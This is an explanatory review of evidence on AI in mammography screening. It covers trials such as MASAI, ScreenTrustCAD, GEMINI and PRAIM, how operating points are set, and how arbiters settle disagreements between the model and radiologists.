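All three simulations did find slightly fewer cancers with the model than without it.

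| Simulation | With the model, per 1,000 women | Two human readers, per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Australia | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| UK and Hungary | 9.7 | 10.1 |

In ScreenTrustCAD, where radiologists discussed disagreements with the model as they arose, replacing one reader with the model increased the number of cancers found. Sossavi and colleagues also cite later work by Marinovich and colleagues, which found that studies that reuse old arbitration decisions underestimate AI's effect on both detection and recalls. A hospital reading such a study should therefore check how the researchers decided what an arbiter would have done.

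### The operating point in live use

Kelly and colleagues had to make the model's operating point stricter at the two London services. They aimed for the model to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader recalled. After the change, the first readers recalled 4.7% of women at both services. The model flagged 6.7% at one, which just met the target, and 10.0% at the other, which missed it by more than three points.

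The researchers had set the original operating point using mammograms that were about eight years old. Since then, services had bought new machines and readers had become more selective. In the older data, the model flagged 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer type of machine, compared with 6.3% for the type before it. Replacing a machine could therefore greatly increase the arbiters' workload even if the model and the women screened stayed the same.

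ScreenTrustCAD produced a similar but smaller surprise. Dembrower and colleagues used old cases to set the model's operating point so that one radiologist and the model would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. The actual gain was larger, and they concluded that a programme may need to reset the operating point repeatedly.

The London run showed that an independent report needn't cause delay. Half of the model's readings were ready within 18 minutes of the scan, while the median wait for the first human reading was about two days.

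### Pooled results for each role

Sossavi and colleagues grouped their 13 studies, which covered about a million examinations, by what the AI did, and pooled the results within each group. The table shows each group's change from reading without AI, with the plausible range in brackets.

| Role of the AI | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | −2% (−8% to +5%) | +12% (−10% to +39%) |
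| Sorter | +2% (−2% to +7%) | −11% (−18% to −4%) |
| Marks shown during the reading | +31% (−10% to +91%) | −3% (−28% to +31%) |

Sorting appears to work best, but these comparisons are weaker than the number of examinations suggests. Only two of the 13 studies, MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, were prospective, meaning researchers set them up before the women were screened. Most of the others applied a model to old mammograms.

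The second-reader result includes the three simulations that gave the model almost no chance to find extra cancers, so the 2% fall is probably too pessimistic. It also includes a German simulation with no arbitration, in which a flag from either the reader or the model counted as a recall. Recalls almost doubled in that simulation, from 2,390 to 4,551. Few programmes would use that rule, so the 12% average rise in recalls is weak evidence of how recalls would change in a service with arbiters.

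The sorting studies had closely matching detection results partly because the researchers chose operating points to preserve each programme's usual sensitivity. The result for visible marks comes from only two studies, and its range is too wide to be very useful.

The review also contains an error that matters for workload. It lists 21% fewer arbitrations in ScreenTrustCAD when the model replaced a radiologist, but the trial's counts show a 21% rise, from 4,104 to 4,972. The rise was often much larger in the simulations. At the vendors' usual operating points, arbitrations rose by 270% in the UK and Hungarian data.

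The pooled figures include only MASAI's early results and leave out more recent work, such as the German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

### EDITH and trials in other fields

MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with reported results when its final results appeared in January 2026, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Researchers began recruiting for a much larger British trial, EDITH, in November 2026. The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) reports that EDITH will test whether AI can replace one of the two readers, with nearly 700,000 women aged 50 to 71 at 30 planned sites.

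At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese news report. The NHS will change its procedure only if reading with AI proves as safe and effective as the current method.

A full answer will take years. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) says the women will take part over the next three years. British women wait three years between mammograms, so a complete count of interval cancers would take up to three more years. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

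*Augmentation or erosion?* names breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas where randomised trials of AI have found the clearest benefits. But in colonoscopy, one doctor usually works alone and sees the AI's marks before deciding, so the colonoscopy trials can't show how an independent model should respond to clinicians who agree. The randomised trials of language models described earlier also tested doctors working alone.

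### What the trials leave open when both readers agree

In MASAI's AI group, about 92% of women had only one reader, so there was no agreement between readers that the AI could contradict. The others had two readers, but both knew the AI's score, and the second also knew the first's decision. Nobody recorded what those two would have decided without AI, so the trial can't show how many of the cancers both would have missed.

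Kelly and colleagues' data include women whom both readers cleared but the model flagged, and show which of them later developed cancer. But the model's flags didn't lead to any recalls, so the study can't show how many of those cancers further tests would have found at the time.

There is also no good test of the opposite disagreement, in which both readers want to recall a woman and the model flags nothing. None of the three studies let the model cancel a recall by itself.

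ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to testing AI objections to two readers who agree. AI alone flagged 1,898 cases, a figure obtained by subtracting the cases the two radiologists sent for discussion from those all three readers sent. Discussing these cases led to 87 recalls and 19 detected cancers, or one cancer for every 100 discussions. That is close to the yield in the Scottish evaluation of Mia.

The true number of cancers among those 1,898 women may be higher, because the 1,811 who were not recalled had no further tests at that point. Some of the objections that the radiologists dismissed may therefore also have been right. The radiologists recalled 4.6% of the 1,898 women, compared with 14.2% of the cases that radiologists had flagged, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists in the discussion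 were less willing to recall women because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious.

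## When the model objects after the readers have agreed

In Stockholm, cases that only the AI flagged went to discussion alongside thousands that a radiologist had flagged. The additional-reader procedure handles the AI-only cases separately. The clinicians first finish double reading, including any arbitration, without seeing the model's result. If they have decided not to recall a woman whom the model flags, at least one more reader looks at the marked images and decides whether to recall her.

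The model can add recalls but can't cancel any, so the programme keeps every cancer that double reading finds. Each additional recall happens only because the model flagged the case, so a programme can count the extra recalls and cancers without a control group. But the procedure adds work without saving any.

### The Hungarian rollout

MaMMa Klinika, a screening provider with four sites in Hungary, began using Mia in this role in 2021. In the first pilot, one senior radiologist reviewed the flags from one site. In the wider pilot, three radiologists independently reviewed every flag from all four sites, and one of them made the final decision using all three opinions. When the procedure became part of routine care in July 2022, only one of the three reviewed each flag.

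| | First pilot | Wider pilot | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 3,746 | 9,112 | 15,953 |
| AI-only flags | 396 (10.6%) | 1,024 (11.2%) | 1,186 (7.4%) |
| Women recalled after review | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Extra cancers found | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| Share of those recalls with cancer | 100% | 59% | 23% |
| Flags per extra cancer | 66 | 79 | 108 |

The wider pilot includes the women from the first pilot, so the first two columns overlap. Over the whole rollout, double reading found 364 cancers and the reviews found another 24, an increase of 7%.

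Every woman recalled in the first pilot had cancer, but fewer than one in four of those recalled in live use did. The operating point doesn't explain the fall. The sites had made it stricter before live use to limit the workload, which should have made the flagged cases more suspicious on average and raised the yield.

More likely, the reviewers became more willing to recall women. They recalled 1.5% of flagged women in the first pilot and 4.0% in live use. In the pilots, women had received a normal result before the review, so a reviewer probably wanted to be fairly sure before reversing it. In live use, women heard nothing until after the review. Each reviewer also no longer had two colleagues' opinions when deciding. Double reading was also finding slightly more cancers in live use (14.9 per 1,000 women, up from 13.8 in the wider pilot), which may have left fewer for Mia to find. Chance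 probably contributed to the perfect yield in the first pilot, since six recalls are compatible with a true yield as low as 61%.

The lower yield, 23%, was still slightly above the 19% for recalls from double reading. The reviews led to 37 needless recalls among almost 16,000 women, compared with 990 from double reading.

MaMMa Klinika could also work out what a stricter operating point would have done. Mia's looser setting flags every case that the stricter one does, so the reviewers' decisions on those cases were already known. In live use, the stricter setting would have produced 457 flags instead of 1,186 and 24 recalls instead of 48, and the reviewers would still have found 10 of the 11 cancers.

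These results come from one provider, and Kheiron, which makes Mia, funded the analysis.

### What Scottish reviewers did with the flags

The Scottish evaluation, GEMINI, used a newer version of Mia on 10,889 women. Mia flagged 1,345 women (12.4%) whom double reading had cleared, a larger share than in Hungary. Two or three senior readers reviewed each flag, with instructions to recall women even for subtle changes. Of the 55 women they recalled, 11 (20%) had cancer, close to the centre's usual rate of 21.9%.

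The reviewers dismissed the other 1,290 flags. In 53.6% of these cases, they looked at earlier mammograms and saw no notable change. In 30.2%, the marked area looked benign, and in 7.0% it was calcium in a blood vessel. Most of the rest were surgical scars, areas that doctors had already investigated, or marks where the reviewers saw nothing.

A member of the team timed the reviews with a stopwatch.

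| Length of review | Flags | Women recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

About 90% of the reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading. De Vries and colleagues conclude that senior readers were willing and able to override the AI quickly. But fast dismissals could also mean that, after hundreds of false alarms, reviewers had stopped expecting to find anything, and the timings don't show which explanation is right.

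A Norwegian study suggests that having earlier mammograms for comparison matters a great deal when radiologists review an AI's objection. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, examined 120 mammograms that two AI models had both scored in their top 5%. Both human readers had passed these women, who remained free of cancer through the next two screening rounds. About 70% of the AI marks were on calcifications (small calcium deposits). Two radiologists reviewed half of the mammograms with earlier images and called 93% of them normal, but called only 58% normal in the half they reviewed without earlier images. They knew that none of the women had cancer, so reviewers in ordinary practice might hesitate even more often without earlier images. Women attending for the first time have no earlier images, so a programme should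 expect more needless recalls among them.

### Where the 10.4% comes from

The University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* gives GEMINI's two main results, that AI increased cancer detection by 10.4% and could cut workload by more than 30%. The first figure comes from the live reviews, which added 11 cancers to the 106 found by ordinary reading. The second comes from a simulation that combined those reviews with using Mia in place of the second reader whenever Mia and the first reader both cleared a woman.

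| Compared with double reading | Live additional reading | Simulated combination |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | +10.4% | +10.4% |
| Women recalled | +11.3% | −0.8% |
| Human readings | +6% | −31% |

A programme that added only the live part would therefore find more cancers but do more work and recall more women. Both workload figures assume one reviewer per flag. The simulated saving falls to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three.

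In the simulation, Mia would still object only after two people had cleared a woman. Its operating point was more sensitive for replacing the second reader than for raising objections, so any case it objected to would already have had a second human reading. But the simulation assumes that first readers would be just as careful knowing that often no colleague would check the case. The gain would also be smaller across the whole programme, because Mia could read only about nine in ten of the examinations it received.

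### About a hundred flags for each cancer

A German programme sent cases flagged only by AI to its ordinary consensus conference instead of to a separate reviewer. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without AI. The conference also reviewed every case to which the AI, Transpara, gave its top score, which added 861 cases. The radiologists recalled 149 of these women and found 10 more cancers, a rise of 9.5%.

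| Programme | AI-only flags per 1,000 women | Share of flagged women recalled | Flags per extra cancer | Recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, live use | 74 | 4.0% | 108 | 4.4 |
| Scotland | 124 | 4.1% | 122 | 5.0 |
| Stockholm | 34 | 4.6% | 100 | 4.6 |
| Germany | 56 | 17.3% | 86 | 14.9 |

The programmes used different software and operating points, but each reviewed roughly 90 to 120 flags for every extra cancer found, similar to the rate in the worked risk example.

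The German radiologists recalled flagged women about four times as often as the others did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. Recalling flagged women more often may therefore add mostly false alarms. But each programme found only 10 to 19 extra cancers, so chance could be hiding a real difference.

### PRAIM and the single-reader alert

The German PRAIM study had a much better ratio, with one cancer for every 11 alerts. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a program called Vara showed an alert when a radiologist marked a case as normal but the program classified it as highly suspicious. The alert highlighted the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and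 204 cancer diagnoses.

One reason for the higher yield is Vara's strict alert threshold. Only 1.5% of cases met it, and radiologists had already marked many of those as suspicious. Vara also used earlier mammograms when they were available.

The other reason is that each alert challenged only one reader's decision, and that reader might have been the only one to miss the cancer. The PRAIM paper says the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise", but this is too strong. In German screening, a case goes to the consensus conference if either radiologist finds it suspicious, so the other reader could have caught some of these cancers without the alert. The published counts don't show how many. PRAIM is therefore good evidence that radiologists will reconsider a decision after a well-chosen alert, but weaker evidence about alerts that contradict two readers who agree.

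The readers' opinions were also not fully independent of the model. Vara labelled more than half of the cases "normal" in the worklist, and radiologists using its viewer could see the labels before opening the images.

These labels also affected which cases entered the AI group. Radiologists chose for each case whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual software, and a case counted as AI-supported if either reader used Vara. Some radiologists used Vara to read the cases labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. As a result, 59.4% of cases in the AI group were labelled normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

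This put more of the likely cancers in the control group and made the AI look less useful than it was. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. After adjusting for the normal label and for which radiologists had read the case, the researchers estimated rates of 6.7 and 5.7, a rise of 17.6% (plausible range 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment held up when they tested it in several ways. Still, more than half of the estimated benefit comes from a correction they had not planned when the study began.

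An American system also flags disagreements with a single reader. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which a breast specialist reviewed the 8% of examinations that the AI flagged as suspicious but the radiologist had cleared. If the specialist agreed with the AI, the original radiologist heard the reasons and made the final decision. Cancer detection was 21.6% higher than before the system was introduced, and recalls were 5.7% higher. But the radiologists had also started using AI during their own readings, so the study can't show how much the specialist reviews contributed.

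### Setting the operating point for objections

A programme can start with the time its reviewers have:

**largest share of women it can flag = reviewing minutes available / (women screened × reviewers per flag × minutes per review)**

Suppose a programme screens 50,000 women a year and has 100 hours of reviewer time, with each review taking a minute. It can handle 3,000 flags (6% of women) with two reviewers per flag, or 6,000 (12%) with one. Mia flagged 12.4% of women in Scotland and would have flagged 8.2% at a stricter setting, so the programme would have time to review every flag only if it used the stricter setting and one reviewer per flag. It would also need enough clinic appointments for the women it recalls.

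The programme must next decide how many extra flags are worth reviewing to find one more cancer. The average number of flags per cancer is misleading, because a looser setting adds cases that are less suspicious than those already flagged. The programme should look at how many extra flags and extra cancers each change in the setting produces.

| | Flags | Recalls | Extra cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
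| Scotland, stricter setting | 896 | 45 | 10 |
| Scotland, setting used | 1,345 | 55 | 11 |
| **Added by the looser setting** | **449** | **10** | **1** |
| Hungary, stricter setting | 457 | 24 | 10 |
| Hungary, setting used in live use | 1,186 | 48 | 11 |
| **Added by the looser setting** | **729** | **24** | **1** |

In Hungary, the average was 108 flags per cancer, but the last cancer took 729 flags. A programme willing to review 200 flags per cancer would choose the looser setting based on the average, but the stricter one based on the extra flags per extra cancer.

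Double reading shows roughly how many extra readings and recalls programmes already accept to find one more cancer. In the Dutch figures quoted earlier, the second reader added 0.8 cancers and 6 recalls per 1,000 examinations, or 1,250 readings and 7.5 recalls for each extra cancer. In Scotland, two or three people read each flag, so the looser setting required a similar effort, roughly 900 to 1,350 readings and 10 recalls for its one cancer. In Hungary, the looser setting required fewer readings per extra cancer than the Dutch second reader but three times as many recalls. By this standard, the Scottish setting is defensible and the Hungarian one looks too loose.

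However, each of these comparisons depends on a single cancer, and one more would have halved the burden per extra cancer found. A programme that finds about one extra cancer per 1,000 women would need to screen tens of thousands of women to choose between two settings with any confidence. Until then, it might use the stricter setting, which would have kept 10 of the 11 cancers in both countries.

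Programmes also have to check the model's setting on local images, as Kelly and colleagues found. Mia flagged 14.6% of all Scottish examinations, including those the readers had recalled, compared with 13.0% in older data from the same centre. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating it, but the team didn't have time. Running the model in the background for a few weeks will show how many flags to expect, but not how many cancers those flags will find.

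Programmes can also change which kinds of findings trigger a flag. Lehnen and colleagues found no cancers among the top-scoring cases where Transpara had marked only calcifications and scored the marked area below 75 out of 100. They suggest no longer flagging these cases, and flagging cases with the second-highest score if the mark is on a mass. In their data, this would have raised the share of cancers flagged from 88.7% to 93.0%, but also the total number of flags from 1,223 to at least 1,759. They devised the rule after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other women.

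### When only the model says normal

The additional-reader procedure ignores the model's result when the clinicians want to recall a woman and the model flags nothing. There is a reasonable case for taking that negative result into account.

In PRAIM's AI group, 8,032 cases that Vara had labelled normal went to the consensus conference because a radiologist was suspicious. The conference recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 had cancer. That is one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every seven among all recalls in the group. Cancelling these recalls because of the label would have spared 1,885 women needless tests but missed 20 cancers. Recalling 95 women to find one cancer would be hard to justify in a programme that accepts 7.5 recalls for each extra cancer.

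The argument has two weaknesses. The figures include cases where only one of the two original readers was suspicious, and recalls that both readers wanted may have contained more cancers. The harm from these false alarms was also limited, since only 82 of the 1,905 women had a biopsy.

The trade-off was much worse in an older simulation, *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*. Letting the AI cancel recalls would have prevented 30.1% of the false alarms but lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%, so the programme would have missed about one in 17 of the cancers its readers had found.

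The cancers a model misses may also be dangerous ones. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, Transpara gave 13 of the 115 cancers less than its top score of 10, and the human readers found all 13. Four of these were triple-negative, a type that often grows quickly and doesn't respond to several common drugs, and three of the four scored 7 or lower. A low score therefore can't rule out this type, though four cases are too few to show that the software is worse than people at finding it.

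A missing flag can also have a technical cause. During GEMINI, a software fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching Mia. A system that treated a missing flag as a normal result could have cancelled recalls among these women.

Some programmes may avoid this disagreement by not having anyone read the cases that the model rates as low-risk. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a 2026 study in which radiologists read only about a third of examinations. Detection and recalls both rose by about 15%. But no one can object to the model's "normal" if no clinician reads the case, so this study can't show what to do when clinicians see something in a case the model calls normal.

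None of this evidence justifies cancelling a recall because the model did not flag the mammogram. At most, a programme could ask another reader to review such recalls, and keep each one unless that reader finds a clear reason to drop it, such as an earlier mammogram showing the same harmless feature. The case for cancelling is even weaker if a doctor has felt a lump, because an image classifier has no access to that finding.

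### Harmless cancers and dismissed flags

Overdiagnosis means finding cancers that would never have caused harm, which may have happened in MASAI. The kinds of extra cancer differed between programmes. In Scotland, seven of the 11 extra cancers were invasive, and three of the four in situ cancers were high-grade, so most were probably worth treating. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, nine of the 10 were invasive, but all nine were a slow-growing type. In PRAIM, the adjusted rate of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the invasive rate rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, which chance could explain. The rate for the highest grade of invasive cancer was lower with AI (0.6 against 0.8 per 1,000). An alert can't remove a cancer a radiologist has already found, so the lower rate suggests chance or some remaining difference between the groups, unless the normal labels led radiologists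 to miss some.

Individual cases can't settle the question, because nobody can observe what a woman's tumour would have done if doctors had left it alone. Yvonne Cook had a small tumour that Mia flagged during GEMINI, then had two operations and a week of radiotherapy. According to the University of Aberdeen, her doctors considered the tumour aggressive, so early treatment may well have spared her something worse.

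Comparing how many cancers appear later with and without AI, as MASAI did for interval cancers, could help. GEMINI can't provide this comparison even after its planned three years of follow-up, because every woman had the same procedure, leaving no group without AI. PRAIM has a control group, but its follow-up results will need the same adjustment for radiologists' choices.

Follow-up can show how many of the dismissed flags were right. Reviewers dismissed 2,140 flags in Hungary and 1,290 in Scotland, and PRAIM's radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. Some of these may have correctly marked cancers. The Hungarian results cover only two to nine months after screening, so the reported sensitivity of 98.4% in live use leaves out most of the cancers that everyone missed.

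Counting later cancers among these women won't be enough, because a few would have developed cancer anyway. If the 1,290 Scottish women had the same risk as the women in the worked example whom the readers and the model all passed, about one would be diagnosed before her next screening. A later cancer also supports the model's objection only if it appears where the model put its mark. Programmes should therefore save the position of every mark and the reviewer's reason for dismissing it, then compare them with the images taken at diagnosis.

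## Settling a disagreement between the model and the clinicians

When the model and the clinicians disagree, an arbiter has to decide what happens to the patient. In the largest study of arbitration with AI, the arbiters' decisions cancelled most of the model's benefit. A hospital should therefore choose its arbiters, and what information they see, as carefully as it chooses the model.

### Who decides, and what they see

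One of the original clinicians can settle the disagreement fastest because they already know the case, but they have to admit a mistake to agree with the model. A clinician new to the case has no earlier answer to defend but needs more time. A panel pools several people's knowledge, but it takes the most time and its members can influence each other.

Breast screening programmes have settled disagreements between the model and the radiologists in three ways. In the German PRAIM study, the radiologist who had just passed a mammogram as normal decided whether to accept the model's alert. Scotland and Hungary used separate reviewers, and in Stockholm two radiologists discussed the case. Nobody has compared these arrangements on the same cases, and their acceptance rates aren't comparable because some programmes flagged a much larger share of mammograms than others.

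Software could also help choose which expert to consult. In *Doubting AI Predictions*, De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022) use experts' past judgments to predict who would disagree with a model on a given case. They tested this on 98 sets of cervical images whose quality six physicians had rated. When the physicians were divided, the better of two methods succeeded 72% of the time in picking someone who disagreed with the model. The same approach can look for an expert who would agree with the model, which is more useful when everyone on the case has rejected its answer. But that expert should only argue the model's side, not decide the case, because a hospital that picks an arbiter for their expected answer is choosing the outcome in advance.

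An arbiter who knows which opinion came from the model can allow for its known weaknesses, such as a tendency to flag harmless calcifications, but can also easily dismiss the model without looking properly. Hiding the source is difficult in mammography, where the model's marks look different from a radiologist's notes, and none of the arbitration studies below managed it.

| What the arbiter sees | How it helps | What can go wrong |
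|---|---|---|
| A flag only | It prompts a second look | The arbiter has to guess what the model reacted to |
| A marked region | It directs the search | Extra or misplaced marks discredit a correct flag |
| A probability | It separates strong flags from weak ones | It misleads if the model is badly calibrated |
| Reasons | The arbiter can check them | Fluent reasons can persuade even when they are wrong |
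| Earlier images or notes | They show whether anything has changed | A slow-growing cancer can look like an old, harmless feature |

A model's advice still influences clinicians when it is worded more softly. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians chose treatment plans for patients with sepsis, and some saw a list of AI "options to consider". Those who saw the list picked a listed plan in 38.5% of cases, while clinicians without AI picked the same plans in 15.6%. When the list included poor options, the share of clinicians choosing them rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. A list of options to avoid had less effect overall, but when it wrongly included a good plan, the share choosing that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

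### How arbiters treated the model's extra cancers

Kelly and colleagues' simulation of Google's model as second reader stopped before arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) added arbiters in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took old mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres and kept 45,602 after exclusions, mostly of images the model couldn't process. One arm of the study used both human readers' original decisions, while the other replaced the second reader's decisions with the model's.

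One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every recall. Pairs drawn from 22 readers judged the resulting 8,732 cases across both arms. Each pair first looked at the current and earlier images. In the AI arm, they then saw the human reader's notes and the model's marks together, without a score, so they always knew which opinion was the model's.

| After arbitration | Two human readers | One human reader and the model |
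|---|---|---|
| Cases arbitrated | 3,449 | 5,283 |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The sensitivities are low because they are measured against every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The AI arm met its target of being no more than five percentage points worse on sensitivity or specificity. The differences in recalls and cancers found could easily be due to chance.

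Ordinary readings fell by 46%, after counting the cases that two people would still have to read. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second if an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. Applying that assumption to their published counts gives a saving of only about a third at each centre, close to the 32% in the earlier simulation.

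The next table shows where the model's advantage was lost. The counts are calculated from the published percentages. "Flagged" means at least one of the two readers, human or AI, recommended a recall.

| When the cancer came to light | Total | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: recalled after arbitration | Human and model: flagged | Human and model: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
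| At this screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Before the next screening | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the human reader and the model had flagged 70 more women with cancer than the two human readers had, but after arbitration the difference was nine. The 17.7% rise in detection that Kelly and colleagues simulated shrank to less than 3%.

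Arbiters also made mistakes without AI. In the arm with two human readers, they dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the original screening had found from the same images. They were working on old cases outside their normal hours, and no patient depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than usual.

### The 93 overruled cancers

The arbiters overruled the model in 93 cases where it had flagged a woman who had cancer or would be diagnosed with it within 39 months. Warren and colleagues compare this number with all 8,732 arbitrations, but the resulting figure of about 1% is not an error rate for overruling the model. The total includes 3,449 arbitrations in which the model took no part, and most of the rest concerned women without cancer.

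What happened to the model's correct flags is more informative. Based on the share of cancer cases with at least one mark, the model must have flagged about 437 women with cancer.

| Whom the model flagged | Flags | Overruled | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women whose cancer the original screening found | About 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Women whose cancer came to light later | About 105 | 80 | 76% |
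| Women without cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The arbiters rarely dismissed cancers that clinicians had already found. But they rejected the model's correct flags for cancers found later about as often as they rejected its false flags.

The model's marks were partly at fault. Experts had recorded the tumour's position in 84 of the overruled cases. The model marked only the wrong place in 36 of these, and marked both the cancer and something else in another 20. It marked only the cancer in just 24. The overruled cancer cases averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all cancer cases.

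Earlier images, which the model doesn't use, may also have contributed. They were available for 75% of the overruled cancers, compared with about half of all arbitrations in the AI arm. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey, 12 considered the model unreliable when earlier images were available. Another common complaint was that it flagged too many calcifications. Dismissing a flag is usually right if the same faint feature appears in a mammogram from three years ago, but some cancers grow slowly enough to look unchanged.

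In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the study, Xi and Golden (2026) call for work on experts' trust and on better explanations. More trust alone would make arbiters accept more false flags as well as more correct ones. Better explanations, fewer stray marks and a model that compares images over time could help them tell correct flags from false ones.

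### Flags from the model and flags from a radiologist

In ScreenTrustCAD, the panel recalled women much less often when only the AI had flagged them than when only one radiologist had. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a follow-up analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, adds the number of recalled women who had cancer. It covers 54,991 women, slightly fewer than the main report.

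| Who flagged the case | Cases | Recalled | Cancers | Share of recalled women with cancer | Flags per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 99 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 206 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 10 |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 70 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 4 |

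The panel recalled three times as many women flagged only by one radiologist as women flagged only by the AI, but found half as many cancers in the first group. One woman flagged only by the AI was 55 and had a 9 mm invasive tumour that had already spread to a lymph node.

The 22% is an average for the 86 most convincing AI-only cases, and the next most convincing would probably have a lower yield, so it doesn't show that the panel should have recalled AI-only cases as readily as the radiologists' cases. Recalling 14.2% of the AI-only cases would have meant about 182 more recalls. If 3.4% of those women had cancer, as among recalls prompted by one radiologist, the panel would have found about six more cancers. The German conference recalled a similar share of AI-only cases, and its low yield also suggests that the extra recalls would have found few cancers.

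AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' caution that mistrust may not explain the low recall rate, because the signs in those images may have been harder for a radiologist to see. The researchers planned to count later cancers among the women the panel did not recall, which would show how many of the AI's flags the panel was wrong to reject.

The table also gives the clearest figures on women whom two radiologists want to recall but the AI doesn't flag. The panel recalled 360 of these women, and nine of them, or one in 40, had cancer. Letting the AI overrule the radiologists would have spared the other 351 women further tests but missed the nine cancers.

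The Stockholm hospital later made AI one of its two regular readers. According to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*, the share of flagged women who had cancer then fell from 7.7% to 6.7%, while the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 15.3% to 22.5%. These figures imply that the panel now dismisses about 70% of flagged cases, up from about half, so its judgment matters more than it did when two people read every mammogram.

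### When arbiters are right to discount a lone model

An arbiter who dismissed every AI-only case in Stockholm without looking would have been right about 99% of the time but missed all 19 cancers. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor test of an arbiter.

A better starting point for the arbiter is the share of similar flags that led to a cancer diagnosis. For cases flagged only by the AI, that share was about 1%. Suppose the programme is willing to make 7.5 recalls to find one more cancer, as the Dutch second readers did. It would then recall women whose risk is above about 13%. To raise the risk from 1% to 13%, the arbiter needs evidence that is about 15 times as likely in a woman with cancer as in one without. If the AI and one radiologist have both flagged the case, the starting risk is almost 10%, and evidence only 1.4 times as likely is enough. The true starting risks are somewhat higher,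 because these figures leave out cancers among the women whom the panel dismissed.

Clinicians can reasonably set a higher bar for a finding that only the model flags than for one that a radiologist flags too. They can also reasonably dismiss a flag because of information the model didn't have, such as the result of an earlier scan.

But arbiters go wrong if they lower the risk again because two colleagues saw nothing. The 1% is the yield among women whom both colleagues had passed, so lowering it would count their agreement twice. A run of false alarms is also no reason to dismiss flags more quickly. At one cancer per 100 flags, there is a 37% chance that the next 100 will contain none.

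Later diagnoses show whether arbiters are discounting the model too much. In the study by Warren and colleagues, arbiters overruled the model's flags on about 2,400 women, and 93 of them, or one in 26, were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Among women the model had not flagged, the rate was about one in 150. So the dismissed flags were still informative about who was at risk, even though most were false and some marked the wrong place.

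### AI in group discussions

On a ward, the clinicians who agreed in the first place are often the ones who settle their disagreement with the model. Experiments outside medicine have tested whether a language model can improve how a group discusses a decision.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three chose between job candidates, and each member had some facts the others lacked. In some groups, a language model summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too fast. The model wasn't told which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups without the model, in 26 of 46 groups where it wrote to members privately, and in 26 of 46 where it wrote to the whole group.

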